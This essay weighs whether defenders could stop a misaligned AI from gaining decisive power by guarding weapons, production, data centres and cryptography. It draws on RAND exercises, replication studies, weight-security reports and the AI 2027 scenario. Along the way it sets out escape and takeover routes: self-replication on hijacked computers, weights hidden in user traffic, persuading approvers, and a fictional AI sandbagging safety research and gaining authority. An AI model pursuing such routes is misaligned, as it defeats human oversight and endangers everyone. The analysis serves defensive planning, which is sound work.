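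The players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure before the AI reached it, but they didn't have a good understanding of what needed defending. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors and asked for more detail about which parts were most at risk. The sectors on that list are too broad for deciding what to disconnect.

Even a better list might not have helped the players much, because they doubted that the government could shut down selected systems at short notice. It would have to know which machines companies were using and get those companies to cooperate, and some manufacturers would be abroad. In one session, players also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to organise a response.

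The right response also depended on who was attacking. The players wanted to act quickly against China if it was responsible, but they needed its help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They saw these plans as incompatible, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

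The exercise is better evidence about whether defenders can identify the critical assets than about whether an AI would need to control them. RAND wrote a scenario in which the AI had already spread everywhere, so the players' choices can't show what a real AI would need to get that far. The players had no time to prepare, but they included people who had held some of the relevant jobs, and they still didn't know which assets to save first.

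### Whether an AI needs a large data centre

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the AI agents are already running on computers around the world. How easily a real AI could spread this widely affects every other route to power, because an AI that people can switch off has to win quickly.

In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, examined the possibility that a misaligned AI could spread copies of itself, usually called rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, says the AI would have to earn money, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when defenders responded. The AI would not need a particular building for any of these steps.

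One copy also doesn't need much hardware. If a developer owns 15% of the world's AI chips and can run a million copies of its best model at once, each copy needs about one seven-millionth of the world's supply. Many companies and universities would own that much, and some would guard it badly.

The evidence that AI can replicate in this way has changed quickly. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* noted that GPT-5 could complete software tasks of just over two hours about half the time, while replication was thought to require the ability to work for weeks. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that AI agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

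Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported tests in which AI agents spread along a chain of computers in different parts of the world. An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to pass an identity check to use it. The paper warns that there would be "no single off switch" once such agents were spreading on their own.

Uuk and colleagues were more cautious, rating the evidence for autonomous replication as only "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. But they covered systems released up to mid-2025, so the newer tests are better evidence of what AI can do now.

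Rules for companies that deploy AI would not solve the problem of rogue replication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places it at the edge of what such rules can address, because nobody has the authority to shut down copies of an AI spread across many organisations' computers.

An AI that can survive is still a long way from decisive power. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A rogue AI might also struggle to grow. If it were discovered, governments and chip makers could probably deny it most new chips, while legitimate developers kept building better models that defenders could use against it.

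#### What an AI needs to operate worldwide

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an advanced AI needs data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity to function on a global scale. It could survive in one place or region with only some of these.

Gruetzemacher aims to take these things away from an AI that has already escaped. He proposes starting with measures that affect at most one data centre. If those fail, governments would shut down groups of data centres, robots and parts of the internet. As a last resort, they would cut off electricity and production. He expects this step to harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, because people depend on the same infrastructure as the AI.

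How much defenders must protect depends heavily on timing. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify. One data centre may be a chokepoint during that period, but not after the AI has built up reserves elsewhere. German factories similarly stopped depending on Schweinfurt once they found other sources of ball bearings.

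Defenders could also create chokepoints on purpose. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from a system under human control, with hardware that no software can override. To gain a robot army, an AI would then have to capture the authorisation system. But anyone who captured it might control every robot at once, so it would need far better protection than the robots do now.

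### Scenarios and the assets they require

We can now apply the blocking-set method to these scenarios. In the table below, "weapons" means existing weapons, and "production" covers factories, laboratories, chemical plants and robots. "Perhaps" means the AI could use the asset but might manage without it. We assume the AI can do without any asset that a scenario's description doesn't mention.

| Scenario | Computing power | Weapons | Production | Communications | Human helpers |
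|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or threats (RAND) | yes | yes | no | yes | perhaps |
| Pathogens (RAND) | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Greenhouse gases (RAND) | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI coordinates military forces (Stix and colleagues) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AI locks staff out of infrastructure (Stix and colleagues) | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
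| Rogue replication | yes | no | no | yes | perhaps |
| Worldwide operation (Gruetzemacher) | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Needed in every scenario?** | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| **On national lists?** | partly | partly | partly | yes | no |

National lists cover communications best, and the United States gives them their own sector. The American list also includes information technology, and the EU's main cybersecurity law covers digital infrastructure, but a small data centre with enough chips to run an escaped AI might not count as critical under either. The US sectors also include weapons manufacturers, chemical plants and some other factories, while the armed forces are mostly responsible for the weapons themselves. No list covers the people an AI might recruit or deceive.

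#### Computing power and communications

Computing power and communications appear in every row almost by definition, because an AI is a program that has to run on something and can't affect the world without some way of sending instructions. Their appearance therefore gives little support to the necessity premise, which requires a small set of actual assets. Each category contains millions.

How many computers defenders have to protect depends on what share of the world's AI chips an AI needs to gain power. Suppose ten companies own 75% of the chips. If the AI needs 30%, protecting those ten companies is enough, because everyone else owns only 25%. If it needs 1%, it could get that from the other owners, who have 25 times as much. Under the earlier assumption about hardware, 1% of the world's chips would run about 67,000 copies of the AI.

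Whether computing power offers a small blocking set therefore depends on how many copies an AI would need, and for how long. Nobody knows either number. A smarter AI might manage with fewer copies, and better software could let each copy run on fewer chips, so a blocking set that was adequate one year could be too small the next.

Communications are even harder to use as a chokepoint. The AI could use any connection that reached the right person or machine, and Gruetzemacher notes that completely shutting down the world's networks would be particularly difficult. In the military scenario, the AI's owners would supply both the computers and the connections, so keeping intruders out would not help.

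#### Weapons and production

Setting aside computing power and communications, no single column covers every scenario. Weapons and production together come closest, covering all but the infrastructure lockout and rogue replication. Neither of those gives an AI decisive power as described. In the lockout, people eventually take the systems offline and recover, though slowly. Rogue replication lets an AI survive, but it would have to do something else to gain power.

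Defending two categories, weapons and production, would therefore block the remaining scenarios. This is the strongest published case for the necessity premise. Nuclear weapons suit selective defence well because only nine countries have them, and all nine already guard them closely.

Production is a much larger category that includes ordinary factories as well as specialised laboratories, so defenders would need to find narrower points within it. The supply of synthetic DNA may be one such point on the pathogen route. The greenhouse gas route would require chemical production on such a scale that inspectors would have a good chance of noticing it. Controlling the DNA supply and inspecting chemical production would not stop the agents in the Robot Insurgency scenario from taking over a car factory.

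The published lists suggest that an AI could find a substitute for human helpers, even on routes where they look like a chokepoint. RAND says the AI must be able to persuade people to help, while Gruetzemacher's five kinds of infrastructure include robots but not people. The AI would need either people or robots to carry equipment, sign for deliveries and repair machines. If defenders secured every robot, the AI could still hire people, probably without telling them they were working for an AI.

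The table also includes only scenarios that somebody has described in enough detail. Adding a ninth could enlarge the smallest blocking set. The obvious candidate is the outcome that Stix and colleagues left out, in which people gradually lose power to AI without any attack. In that scenario, an AI might already have computers, connections and willing helpers, and might never need to use a weapon or a laboratory.

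## Whether the decisive assets can be held against a superhuman attacker

A small blocking set is useless if the AI can take the assets in it. The holding premise is the claim that defenders can keep those assets from an attacker as capable as the AI. The record of human attackers can't settle whether the premise is true, because a misaligned AI might be better than any of them at finding software flaws and persuading people.

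### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two RAND researchers, make the most direct case that the decisive assets can be held against a superhuman attacker. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, they argue that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be bound by physics, information theory and limits on computation. They call this a hypothesis and don't claim that any defence would be perfect.

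In one thought experiment, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. At first AIvan can only find keys stored on a computer, but by the end it is inventing new physics. As its abilities grow, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals, adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and, as a last resort, use a one-time pad.

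A one-time pad is a list of random numbers as long as the message. Alice shifts each letter by the next number on the list, and Bob uses the same list to shift it back. If AIvan intercepts five letters, any five-letter message could have produced them with some pad, and every pad is equally likely. AIvan therefore learns only the length of the message, however intelligent it is.

But Alice and Bob have to exchange the pad in person, guard it and never use it twice. AIvan could still steal the pad, read the message over Bob's shoulder or trick Alice into sending a different one.

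Limiting outgoing bandwidth could stop an AI from quickly copying itself out of a building, but not from sending instructions to somebody outside. At one megabit a second, a terabyte, which is roughly the size of a large AI model, takes about 93 days to send. A 1,000-character message takes less than a hundredth of a second.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that a determined superintelligence might get through all these layers. They expect each layer to make it use up time, computing power or energy and to give defenders another chance to notice it. Their value therefore depends on defenders noticing the attack and being able to respond.

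### Several people who must all agree

Attackers often get past good technical defences by deceiving a person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that even a very capable AI cannot be sure of persuading someone, and that a failed attempt may expose the AI. Defenders can also require several people to approve any dangerous action.

Suppose five people must all approve, and the AI has a 0.3 chance of persuading each of them. If the chances are independent, it persuades all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. An AI that could quietly try 100 such groups would have about a 22% chance of persuading everyone in at least one group.

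The AI probably couldn't do so without being reported. If half of the people who refuse also report the approach, each person has a 0.35 chance of raising the alarm, and there is only about a 12% chance that none of the five does. An AI that kept trying new groups until it succeeded or somebody reported it would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. Reports provide most of the protection against repeated attempts.

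This calculation assumes that the approvers decide independently. If one argument works on everybody, five approvers are no better than one and the AI's chance goes back to 0.3. Even a 5% chance that the AI has such an argument puts the overall risk at 5% or more, about 20 times the independent figure. The argument needn't be brilliant, because five officers who look at the same falsified screen may all approve for the same good reason. Approvers are closer to independent if they work for different organisations and check the facts in different ways.

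Allowing for absences also weakens the scheme. Vermeer and Heitzenrater mention shared secrets, in which several people hold pieces of a key and a set number of them must combine their pieces to use it. If any five of eight holders are enough, the organisation can still use the key when three are ill or asleep. But the AI can also fail with three people and still get the key, which raises its chance of success to about 5.8%.

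Nobody knows whether 0.3 is a reasonable figure. In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI trying to talk volunteers into releasing it, and won three games out of five. At that rate, five independent approvers would all give in about 8% of the time. Five games against volunteers are weak evidence of how trained staff would do, and weaker evidence of how they would do against an AI more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

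### What human attackers have already beaten

The Existential Risk Observatory disputed RAND's earlier study of extinction in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, but it was more sympathetic to the safeguards paper. It liked having several approvers, and it saw a large advantage in defending the target instead of controlling the AI, because a well-defended target is protected against every AI, including one that a criminal has downloaded and stripped of its safeguards.

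It objected, though, that human attackers have already beaten several of the safeguards RAND relies on. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Attackers have also tricked people into giving away their passwords, which gets around good encryption without breaking it.

Stuxnet is a fair example, but it doesn't show that air gaps are worthless. Breaching the air gap in that case apparently took a large, well-funded government operation, and the malware eventually spread far enough for outsiders to find it. So the air gap made the attack harder and helped to expose the attackers, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater would predict. But the exposure came after the damage had begun, which would be too late against a takeover.

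The Observatory's second objection is that defenders may not have enough time. RAND's approach requires them to test their safeguards repeatedly as AI improves, and each round of upgrades could take years. Defenders might keep up with an AI that improved slowly, but not with one that went from human level to far beyond it in a few months.

The Observatory also doubted that defenders could protect enough. An AI might need to kill only 1% of the world's people to frighten the rest into submission. It could try to do this with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or by turning water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars against the people who use them.

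Keeping five approvers on duty around the clock at one site takes 840 hours of work a week, or 21 full-time jobs. Covering 10,000 sites would take 210,000 people, which would be very expensive. Ten sites would take 210, which a government could easily afford. This objection is therefore strong against a plan to harden the whole world, but much weaker if the necessity premise is true and only a few assets have to hold.

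### How far cryptography can be taken as fixed

Most of these safeguards need cryptography at some point. It lets a missile crew check that an order is genuine, a machine reject a forged software update, and a system confirm that five approvals came from five different people.

Cryptography gets some of its protection from the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. An attacker with a shortcut would need less time. Nearly all the cryptography in everyday use, unlike the one-time pad, depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Nobody has proved that a quick method doesn't exist, and AI has become very good at finding new mathematics.

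#### The lattice results

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack on some kinds of lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and these systems are secure only if particular points in the grid are hard to find. Structured lattices repeat a pattern, which makes the system faster but gives an attacker something to exploit. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main US standards meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, use structured lattices.

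The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. It is also far slower against the actual standards than older attacks that are already impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (a 302-digit number) even against the smallest versions of the standards.

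With the new attack, the difficulty grows much more slowly as *n*, the size of each structured part of the lattice, increases. If an attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2²⁵⁶. If it takes about *n* to the power log₂*n* steps, a simplified version of the new attack's formula, the same doubling multiplies the work by only 2¹⁷, or about 131,000. Increasing *n* therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. The present standards keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by adding more parts, so the result applies to them less directly.

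The review group of cryptographers expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten real systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. But Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

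The group mentions in a footnote that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Other researchers have already used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. Vermeer and Heitzenrater count computational complexity among the limits that would bind a superintelligence. Such limits surely exist, but people don't always know where they are.

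#### The unpublished results

Two days after Anthropic's publication, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected systems. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says the discoveries came from both OpenAI and Anthropic and are separate from the lattice papers.

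An NSA advisory listed cryptographic algorithms to find and replace. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). Matishak and Martin point out that the advisory doesn't say so. Experts interviewed by Geller saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

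The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this confidence appears to concern only the published lattice work. NIST also said it would soon bring forward the dates for retiring older algorithms.

The current deadlines show how slow such a change is. Under an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, organisations have until 2030 to move their high-value assets to post-quantum key exchange, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

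Defenders should therefore assume they may have to replace most cryptography. The review group recommends designing systems so that one scheme can be swapped for another quickly, and using hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 5% chance of being broken in the next ten years, and the chances were independent, the chance of both being broken would be 0.25%. An AI that was good at mathematics in general might well break both, so the true figure is probably higher.

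The AI companies told the government what they had found. A misaligned AI that discovered a similar attack could keep it to itself, and defenders would go on trusting the broken scheme.

### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the most promising candidate for selective defence. Only nine countries have them, and orders to launch them can come from only a fairly small number of places.

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, but launching a land-based missile normally requires two officers in each of two separate launch centres to act together. That resembles the scheme with five approvers, except that the crews check only whether the order is genuine, not whether the president was right to give it. If an AI could forge a valid order, the same forgery would work on all four officers. It wouldn't need a forgery if it deceived the president into giving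 the order.

#### Commitments to human decision

The United States has put the principle of human control over nuclear weapons into law, in Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, says that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but keeps the final authorisation with people. The text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human actions. It doesn't describe a mechanism for achieving this.

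Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, 75 countries that have renounced nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to ensure human control of its arsenal. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). They did so over a treaty that would abolish their weapons, so the boycott doesn't show that they reject human control, but it does mean that no country with nuclear weapons joined the call.

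#### The gap before the decision

These commitments cover the moment of decision much more than the information the decision-maker receives. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and its early-warning systems already use semi-automated methods to detect and track possible launches. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is also entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. It doubts that a leader has meaningful control if AI wrote the assessments or left no time to question them. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that present AI systems, even without being misaligned, could push leaders towards war just by overwhelming them with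 information in a crisis.

Independent evidence helped expose a false alarm in 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false partly because ground radar showed nothing. If one AI had processed both the satellite and the radar data, the radar check might have repeated the satellite system's mistake.

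The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out a fail-safe review, an independent examination of how its weapons could be used by accident or without authorization. Such a review would help most if it found where seemingly separate warnings pass through the same software.

The gap matters less for decisive power than for the risk of war. An AI that tricked a president into a launch would cause a catastrophe but still wouldn't control the weapons. To rule by threat, it would need to control whether and when they were launched. Gaining that control is much harder than deceiving someone once, and the existing codes, crews and guards are designed to prevent it.

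### DNA synthesis

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus or toxin from its genetic sequence usually needs a company to make the DNA. These companies operate in many countries, and no government controls them all. Many belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen their orders. Software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and staff investigate any match and check who the customer is.

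The software looks for resemblance, which became a problem once AI tools became able to redesign proteins, because a redesigned protein may do the same thing as the original with a quite different sequence. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025). They used openly available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran the sequences through four screening programs, without making any of the proteins.

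The programs missed many of the variants. The researchers told the suppliers before publishing and helped them write fixes. Afterwards, the programs caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

This was a success for the defenders, who found the hole before anybody is known to have used it. A single repair to a screening program also protects every company that uses it, so this asset has some of the advantages of a shared supplier. But a patient attacker could exploit the remaining 3%. If each of 100 different designs had an independent 3% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 95% of the time. Still, every failed order gives a company a chance to call the police, and an attacker can't be sure that a design that passes will work.

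Companies that screen badly or not at all are probably the larger gap. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The customer was a real research organisation, which may have reassured some suppliers. An AI could also order through a real research organisation by deceiving or paying an employee. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, and if they don't order from a company, only the machine can screen the request.

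The law did little to close these gaps at the start of 2026. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, but it didn't bind the suppliers. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. The European Commission proposed its own biosecurity rules in December 2025, and in January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make suppliers screen their orders. Even if both became law, an attacker could look for a supplier in a country covered by neither, which is easy because the product fits in an envelope.

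Screening DNA synthesis makes it harder to build a pathogen but does not yet prevent it. To make synthesis a chokepoint, governments would have to get nearly every supplier and every maker of benchtop machines to screen, and keep the screening effective as AI design tools improve.

### Frontier models and data centres

A few companies control the most capable AI models. The main asset they must guard is a model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable computers and remove its safeguards.

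In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. The budgets below are its rough figures for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | $10 million |
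| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND judged that nobody could reach level 5 at the time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

The budgets already look dated. The hacker who broke into more than 100 companies in the autumn of 2026 spent about $5,000 on AI, which is a level 2 budget. Those companies were easier targets than an AI developer, but money now buys an attacker far more skilled work than in 2024. A company that built its defences for level 3 would have to check whether they still stop the attackers RAND meant that level to cover.

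#### Current practice

Companies have adopted some of the measures Vermeer and Heitzenrater favour. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights and required a second person to approve some kinds of access. It aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but did not claim to stop the most sophisticated states.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts in AI, security and government what the field should do next. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the 2024 report, also worked on this one. The answers suggest that much work remains. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage ranked first in importance, hardware that protects weights while a model is running ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights ranked eighth. The paper says people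 still have to design and build the module. It also discloses that several of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

The US government has mostly offered guidance. Under the 2026 defence act, the NSA's AI Security Center must write advice on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. LawAI notes that the act also addresses the physical and digital security of AI systems the military buys, which could raise standards at companies that want military contracts.

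#### The proposal to designate AI

In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the sector would include model weights, data centres, specialised chips and the systems developers use to test and align their models. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that so many other sectors rely on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several sectors. They also worry about physical attacks. Iranian drones have already struck Amazon data centres.

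Designation would give AI companies free help with incident response, security software and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, perhaps through an existing sector. But he predicts a fight over which department would lead, and notes that the space and cloud computing industries have asked for the same status.

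The proposal would fill an obvious gap in the national list. By itself it wouldn't bring any company up to RAND's level 5, because it would add few new duties. It is also designed to limit damage, and so to keep AI services running. Against a misaligned AI, the people in charge might need to stop a data centre quickly, and backup power, spare connections and an agreement to restore its service first would make this harder. A designation could require operators to plan both for keeping a data centre running and for stopping it quickly.

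#### When the attacker is the model

All the defenses described so far guard the weights against outsiders. They help against some misaligned AIs, because criminals or a foreign government that stole a model might run it with weaker controls than its developer used, and nobody else could switch it off. But the developer's own model is already inside these defenses. It runs on the company's servers, and users and company staff give it work.

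Some of the same measures also restrain the model. A limit on outgoing data applies no matter who sends it, so a model that tried to copy itself out would also need the 93 days in the earlier example. But a public service needs a much wider connection. If a company sends its users a terabyte of text a day, and the model could hide stolen data in 1% of it, it could send out a terabyte of weights in 100 days. Somebody outside would have to collect and assemble the pieces, and monitors might notice something odd in the text, but the limit is still a far weaker obstacle than it appears.

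Hardware that encrypts weights while a model is running can keep a dishonest administrator from reading them, but it doesn't stop the model itself, which runs inside that protection and can act on whatever the company has connected it to. Requiring human approval helps only if the model can't take the action that matters without it. If the model writes the software that counts the approvals, somebody other than the model has to check that software.

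The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked research on "AI self-attacks", in which a model attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, fifth for cost-effectiveness, but did not place it among their ten most important priorities. Those ten did include two related items on AI agents, rules for granting them permissions (third) and a framework for managing their risks (tenth). Formal proofs that a system blocks certain actions, such as sending out weights without permission, came ninth. Such a proof would apply equally to a thief and to the model, as long as the real hardware behaved as the proof assumed.

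Recent experience suggests that the inner defenses are weaker than the outer ones. Johnson reports that frontier models have escaped from test environments and hacked live systems on the internet. Those environments were meant to contain the models, which were far from superintelligent.

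## Routes to power that pass outside the protected assets

A misaligned AI that already works for its developer may be able to gain power without breaking into anything. People could give it authority, sell it what it needs, or gradually hand over the jobs that let them influence events. Guards around weapons and data centres offer little protection against an AI that has the owner's permission to be there.

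### Authority that people hand over

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast with two endings. In the darker one, a misaligned AI takes over the world, mostly through steps that people allow it to take.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI called Agent-4 in September 2027. Agent-4 wants to gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. It handles the company's cybersecurity, but it doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because it can gain more by staying and appearing trustworthy.

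OpenBrain's safety researchers soon have reason to suspect Agent-4. It does better at some safety research when an older model adds random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, so two changed votes would have stopped it.

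The successor, Agent-5, earns more authority by giving excellent advice. Cabinet officials, members of Congress and military leaders talk to it for hours every day. In 2028, it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both countries let AI run special manufacturing zones, which are soon making a million robots a month. In 2029, the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the old AIs' goals and kills almost everyone in 2030.

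By then the AI has computing power, communications, weapons and production, and it got nearly all of them from their owners. Officials in the story had prepared an emergency shutdown system for data centres but never had enough agreement to use it against Agent-4 or Agent-5.

The story in "AI 2027" doesn't depend on an AI that can talk anyone into anything. "AI 2027" says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

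A story can't show how likely this outcome is, and in this one many things have to go wrong in sequence. But the necessity premise applies to every route to power, so even one workable route in which owners willingly hand over their assets is a problem for it. Defenders could still count weapons and factories as a blocking set, but "holding" them would have to include refusing to give them up.

#### Buterin's reply

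In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the takeover would be much harder than the story suggests. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though scientists in the story have cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

His main example is a biological attack. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would normally pass to 15 people would reach fewer than one on average and die out. Sensors that read the genetic sequences of unfamiliar viruses could also stop a pathogen from spreading unnoticed.

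Buterin expects defenders to win in cybersecurity too, at least for the most important software, because developers will have AI that finds flaws before release. To protect people from persuasion by a more powerful AI, he wants them to have their own AI that runs on their own devices, serves their interests, and checks the more powerful AI's output.

He doesn't expect humans to win such a war cleanly. But an AI already in a comfortable position might not attack if it thought the attack could partly fail.

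Buterin is arguing for something close to the opposite of selective defence. He wants to make the whole world harder to attack instead of guarding a few assets, which would avoid much of the displacement problem. His plan has three preconditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all.
- Consensus-1 can't hack every other country's or city's defences at once.
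- It doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to prepare a defence.

#### The discussion on LessWrong

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, with a detailed reply (Kokotajlo, 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). He agreed that such defences might prevent a single decisive strike, and admitted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. But he didn't think the defences would win the war. He argued that even if France's power grid could resist superintelligent hacking, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in both the United States and China.

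Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Buterin's first precondition was meant to deal with this, because no single AI would control all the armed forces, even within the United States. He wasn't convinced, because he doubted that American police forces with AI could compete with the national military. Splitting the military between different companies' AIs might help, but if all of them were misaligned, they could work together and share the gains.

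Abram Demski argued that people in the scenario would depend on AI to develop the defences, and that the best AIs would all be on the same side. Those AIs could fail to produce the defence that mattered, or produce a poor version of it.

Tom Davidson thought people might catch AIs neglecting the defensive technologies that would stop them. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and separately ask human experts for their 50. If the experts had a very good idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that experts and the public already disagree with AI companies about what the companies should do, and nobody treats each disagreement as proof of bad intent. An AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

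Davidson also suggested that humans could make deals with misaligned AIs. If one AI reported the others in exchange for a reward, their conspiracy would fail. Finnveden supported offering such deals but doubted that people would credibly offer enough or be able to tell which accusations were true.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a trustworthy AI would be close behind the leading one. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the lead, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month gap might not matter much, because factories and other infrastructure take years to build.

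The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a closer race, in which two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. That would give Buterin his strong second AI, though that AI might not be trustworthy.

Buterin's arguments are most convincing about the killing in 2030. But in the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month when humans have a plausible chance of keeping control. Air filters and virus sensors would do little to stop a government from giving Agent-5 more authority that winter. A second AI that gave officials independent advice might prevent this, if it was trustworthy and they trusted it.

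### Losing influence without an attacker

AI 2027 involves an AI that seeks control, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans can lose control even if no AI sets out to take it.

They first observe that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Workers can strike, customers can boycott, and a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens productive and fairly content. People also steer the economy unintentionally by earning money and spending it on what they want.

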